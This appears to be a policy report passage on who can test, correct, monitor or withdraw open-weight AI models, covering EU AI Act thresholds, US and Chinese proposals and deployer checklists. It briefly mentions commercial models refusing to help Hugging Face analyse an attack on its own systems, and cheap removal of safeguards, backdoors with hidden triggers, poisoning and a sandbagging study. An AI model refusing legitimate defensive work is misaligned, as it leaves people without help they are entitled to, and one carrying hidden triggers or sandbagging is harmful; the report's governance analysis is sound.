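Several organisations can stand between a model's developer and its users, as with the coding tool Cursor. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes how Anysphere, the American company behind Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A hosting company might run this model for Anysphere, and a bank might let its programmers use Cursor on its software. Anysphere is both the modifier and the product builder here, but in other cases these are separate companies.

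| Organisation | Can test | Can correct | Can monitor | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data and its training records | Its next version | Its own hosted service | Its own service and download page |
| Modifier | The original weights and its own version | Its own version | Its own service, if it runs one | Its own version, unless it has published the weights |
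| Hosting company | The weights and the way it serves them | Its settings and filters | Traffic on its servers | Its hosted copy |
| Product builder | The whole product, with its tools and filters | The product, including the choice of model | Use of the product | The product |
| Deploying organisation | The product on its own work | Its settings and permissions | Its own staff's use | Its own use |
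| Proprietary developer, for comparison | The model, its data and its records | The model, for every customer | All traffic on its service | The whole service |

Only Moonshot can inspect Kimi K2.5's training data, and only the bank knows which of its systems Cursor can reach. The developer of a proprietary model can check far more of this itself, but it doesn't know the bank's systems either. The bank therefore has to test the product on its own work, whether the model is open or proprietary.

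Nobody in an open model's supply chain can withdraw every copy. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. If the attacker ran the model on a private computer, DeepSeek could not have switched it off.

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a proprietary one, but few developers seem to run the tests that open-weight models need. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for these models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

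### Ownership, licences, control and legal duty

With a proprietary service, one company usually owns the weights, sets the terms of use, runs the computers and answers to regulators. Publishing the weights splits these roles among different parties.

Moonshot keeps whatever legal rights it has in Kimi K2.5's weights after other people download them. Its licence lets them use the weights on certain conditions. A permissive licence such as MIT, which Z.AI chose for GLM-5, sets almost no conditions and disclaims any warranty, so a company that finds a fault in GLM-5 has no right under the licence to have it fixed.

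Some licences forbid harmful uses. This gives the developer grounds to sue if it learns of a breach, but it doesn't stop the model from running. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that use restrictions don't reliably carry over when people modify a model and upload the result.

Whoever runs the computer controls the copy of the model on it. In the Cursor example, the hosting company could change the model's settings or switch it off without owning the weights, although its contract with Anysphere might forbid this.

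An organisation can have legal duties for a model it no longer controls. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that, under the EU guidelines, a developer keeps its duties for a model after another company builds it into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. The company that builds the product has separate duties for the finished system.

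### What the EU asks of open developers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate either language or images or video from text. The Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

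The Act lifts the documentation duties for qualifying open-source models, and their developers need not appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. The copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and license the model so that anyone can use, modify and share it. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer that charges for commercial use loses the exemption. This could affect some Chinese models. The House committee reports that their new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

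The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. Publishing a model's weights is a reasonable substitute for documentation because it gives outsiders some of the same information, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must therefore evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public.

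A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × (weights used per token) × (training tokens)

A model that uses 30 billion weights per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is well above the threshold for a general-purpose model but only about a quarter of the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so a capable model can stay below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

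Providers of systemic-risk models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to give them enough access for the tests. That access can include the model's activations, its written reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards. Publishing the weights provides some of this access, but too late for testing before release.

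The public training summary is much less useful to testers than the data itself, but it can show them what kinds of sources the developer used, which helps them decide where to look for poisoning.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that changes someone else's model can become a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

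For the invented model above, a third is 9 × 10²³ FLOP. A modifier who trained all the model's weights would need more than 5 trillion tokens to pass it. The table compares this with some smaller changes, assuming 1,000 tokens per fine-tuning example.

| Change to the model | Tokens of further training | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights, or rewriting the standing instructions | None | 0% |
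| Fine-tuning once on 128 examples | 128,000 | About 0.000001% |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text | 300 million | 0.002% |
| Adapting the model to a specialised field | 100 billion | 0.7% |
| Passing the threshold | More than 5 trillion | More than 33% |

The change in the second row is roughly as large as the attacks that restored supposedly unlearned biology knowledge in Che and colleagues' experiment. The third row matches the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach hazardous biology to filtered models. Either change could greatly affect safety, but both are far below one third.

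The costs differ just as widely. The House committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. At the price used earlier, a third of the compute for the larger Olmo 3 model would cost about $900,000, even though that model is much smaller than Z.AI's.

Small modifications by several companies can also add up to a large change. If three companies in turn each add a fifth of the original training compute, the final model has had 60% more compute than the original, though no single company has added as much as a third.

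The compute threshold is a poor guide to which modified models need another safety test, and a modifier who stays below it still has good reason to run one. Its advantages are that compute is easier to measure than danger and that a high threshold spares small modifiers a lot of paperwork. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face alone, and most of their makers could not do a provider's work.

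Under this rule, a company that modifies a model could also become a provider only because the original developer had not disclosed its compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute must use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model poses systemic risk. For the invented model, the first threshold is equivalent to about 185 billion tokens, 27 times less than the usual one.

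A modifier who becomes a provider usually must document only the changes and the new training data. But if the model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for that risk and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by that developer is part of the same model's lifecycle.

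Product builders also have duties, but the strictest are not yet in force. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Until then, a company could fine-tune a model for a high-risk use, accidentally weaken its refusals, and face neither a provider's duties nor the high-risk rules. Other laws, such as data protection law, would still apply.

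### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or joined informal talks with the office. The other covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not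 name the recipients, though its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

Open-weight developers will find the monitoring questions harder to answer. For gpt-oss, OpenAI would have to rely on reports from users and hosting companies, and on publicly available modified versions.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These accounts describe requests and questions but no penalties, and they are too early to show whether the office will use its power to test a model itself.

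### Voluntary tests and proposed bans in the United States

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements and has a mandate to look for backdoors in foreign adversaries' systems. It can publish its findings but can't order a developer to fix a model. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced a multi-agency task force in May 2026 to evaluate frontier models before release.

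MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the US government's voluntary review programme, but that it apparently excludes open-weight models, including American ones from companies such as Meta and Reflection AI. If so, the programme leaves out the models that most need review, because developers can't recall open-weight models.

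States can impose binding duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including models with open weights. The largest of these companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The Act doesn't require an outside audit. Its threshold is about 37 times the compute used to train the invented model, so a strong open-weight model could fall well below it.

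On 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China published a joint report with 12 recommendations on Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the two Republican chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees also propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities.

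One group of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The committees found that much of the use of Chinese models in the American economy is hard to track. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, showing that 60% of its American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures don't include models that companies run on their own hardware.

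The Trump administration is considering a rule that could help with this by making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Supporters hope to discourage the use of these models without banning them, so the rule may work better as a deterrent than as a source of information. A customer who sees "Qwen" on a website can't tell from that which version the company uses, how it has changed the model or who has tested it. An inventory with the exact version, base model and test results would be more useful, and equally so for American models.

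The report's evidence on risk is weaker than its proposals. Uren calls that evidence "a bit handwavy" because the warning that ordinary evaluations may miss some problems applies to any AI system. The future of the recommendations is also uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so both committees will have new chairs in January.

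### China's rules and Z.AI's framework

Chinese officials are trying both to promote open-weight models and to limit their dangers. The House committee notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* cites a Reuters report that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones.

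An expert panel had suggested that developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would stay unpublished or within China. These were proposals in the summer of 2026, and The Decoder reports that the scope and timing of any rules were still undecided.

TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, has focused on the duties of developers and open-source communities. According to Tse and colleagues, its AI Safety Governance Framework calls on them to develop shared rules, tell users what security responsibilities come with downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues refer to version 2.0 of the framework, but their bibliography lists version 3.0, from September 2026.

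Their own document, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, is more detailed. It sorts models into three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious modification, so the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as a staged release or access for approved researchers.
- Red: the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, so the developer suspends the release.

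To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could make it do, and how much harm society could absorb. The developer must judge all four together, and the framework gives no formula for doing so, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosts, platforms and defenders to limit the damage.

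Z.AI is itself a developer, and its framework leaves the decision to developers. The document presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example but doesn't give the model's zone. Publishing the zone and the evidence for it would have been a useful demonstration.

The framework also requires developers to run worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning before release. OpenAI ran these tests on gpt-oss, but most other developers would probably have to change their practice to comply.

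Another part of the framework is less strict, reserving the most intensive testing and third-party audits for open-weight models that exceed the proprietary frontier and allowing lighter checks for those well below it. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's own advice to set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models. An open-weight model a year behind the frontier could still help an attacker more than a stronger proprietary model that refuses harmful requests. The amount of testing should depend mainly on what the model can do after modification, and only partly on how it compares with other models.

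Tse and colleagues recognise that a developer's internal controls aren't passed on with a model's weights. They recommend that modifiers, hosts and deploying organisations set up their own controls. They leave open who should be held responsible for the harm when somebody modifies a published model for a harmful purpose.

### The case against restrictions

Some people worry that governments will respond by restricting open-weight models too broadly. Their argument has three main parts: research, competition and defence.

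Outside researchers need models they can inspect and change. The sandbagging game and *AuditBench* both used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers could modify because Meta had published the weights. Without such models, most of this work would have to happen inside AI companies or with their permission.

Open-weight models also give buyers an alternative to a few large suppliers. In an August 2026 industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories argue that open-weight models increase competition and give Americans more control over their technology. The signatories have a commercial interest in this argument, but customers also report savings. Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială* reports that the German search company Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with open-source ones, including Chinese models, and claims to have cut its costs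 by about half.

The best evidence on defence comes from Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems in July 2026. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the company used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when it would normally have taken days, and kept sensitive data on its own machines. Uren concludes that an outright ban on foreign open-weight models makes no sense, though he accepts that people can easily remove the models' safeguards.

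This argument is strong against a general ban but much weaker against narrower rules. Researchers could still study Qwen if the government stopped using it in federal systems, and a test before release would delay publication without preventing it. Small developers would find such tests harder to afford, which is a good reason to require them only for the most capable models and to provide public testing facilities. American open models have some support in both parties. The Republican chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, and Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, quote the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna arguing that the United States must lead on open source.

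### What a deploying organisation can check

An organisation that wants to use an open-weight model has to act before these disputes end, but it can decide what evidence it needs before relying on the model.

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) is an early guide from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people and held a workshop with industry. They proposed that the supplier and the customer fill in a "system card" together. It covers the system's purpose and legal compliance, its supply chain, its performance and security, its ethical risks, and the checks that must continue after deployment. The completed card becomes the assurance case, the body of evidence that the system meets the customer's requirements.

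The method needs people who can judge the evidence and contracts that oblige the supplier to provide it. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model usually has no such contract. Powell and Oswald allow for this by having the customer collect all the evidence alone, but the card's sections on training data may then stay largely empty. One of their interviewees called the origin of data the "biggest issue" with third-party AI.

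The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is a more practical checklist, and an ordinary IT department could follow most of it:

1. Before downloading, check who published the model, what base model it came from and what the licence permits. Record the exact version, and prefer file formats that can't run code.
2. Before testing, compare the hashes and scan every file.
3. Run the model first in an isolated environment, without real passwords or sensitive data. Test it on a fixed set of tasks that includes attacks, and save the results.
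4. Before deployment, limit the files, networks and tools the model can reach. Name an owner, set a review date and plan how to go back to an earlier version.

The checklist ends with three questions, and a "no" to any of them should pause approval. One is whether the organisation can trace where the model came from and what its developer trained it on. Taken literally, this would rule out gpt-oss, GLM-5 and most other open-weight models, along with the leading proprietary ones, because their developers don't publish the training data. A university that still wants to use these models will have to accept a partial answer. It could record what it doesn't know and keep the model away from its most sensitive systems.

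DoorDash, the American delivery company, told the House committees that it takes a similar approach. It checks hashes, permits only secure file formats and treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. The last precaution is especially useful because it can limit the damage from a backdoor that no scanner has found. If the model needs approval to send money or delete files, a hidden trigger can't make it do either, as long as the approver notices that something is wrong.

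Public bodies can run their own tests too. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Politico, reported in October that the EU's Joint Research Centre was evaluating Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. The centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure infrastructure and has not negotiated special access with their developers. The European Commission has no plans to use the models itself. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing several Chinese models, and the two bodies are to build a joint testing platform.

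A public tester can choose when to start testing an open-weight model, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait for access to proprietary ones. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, but got Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in September, five months after Anthropic first announced its Mythos work.
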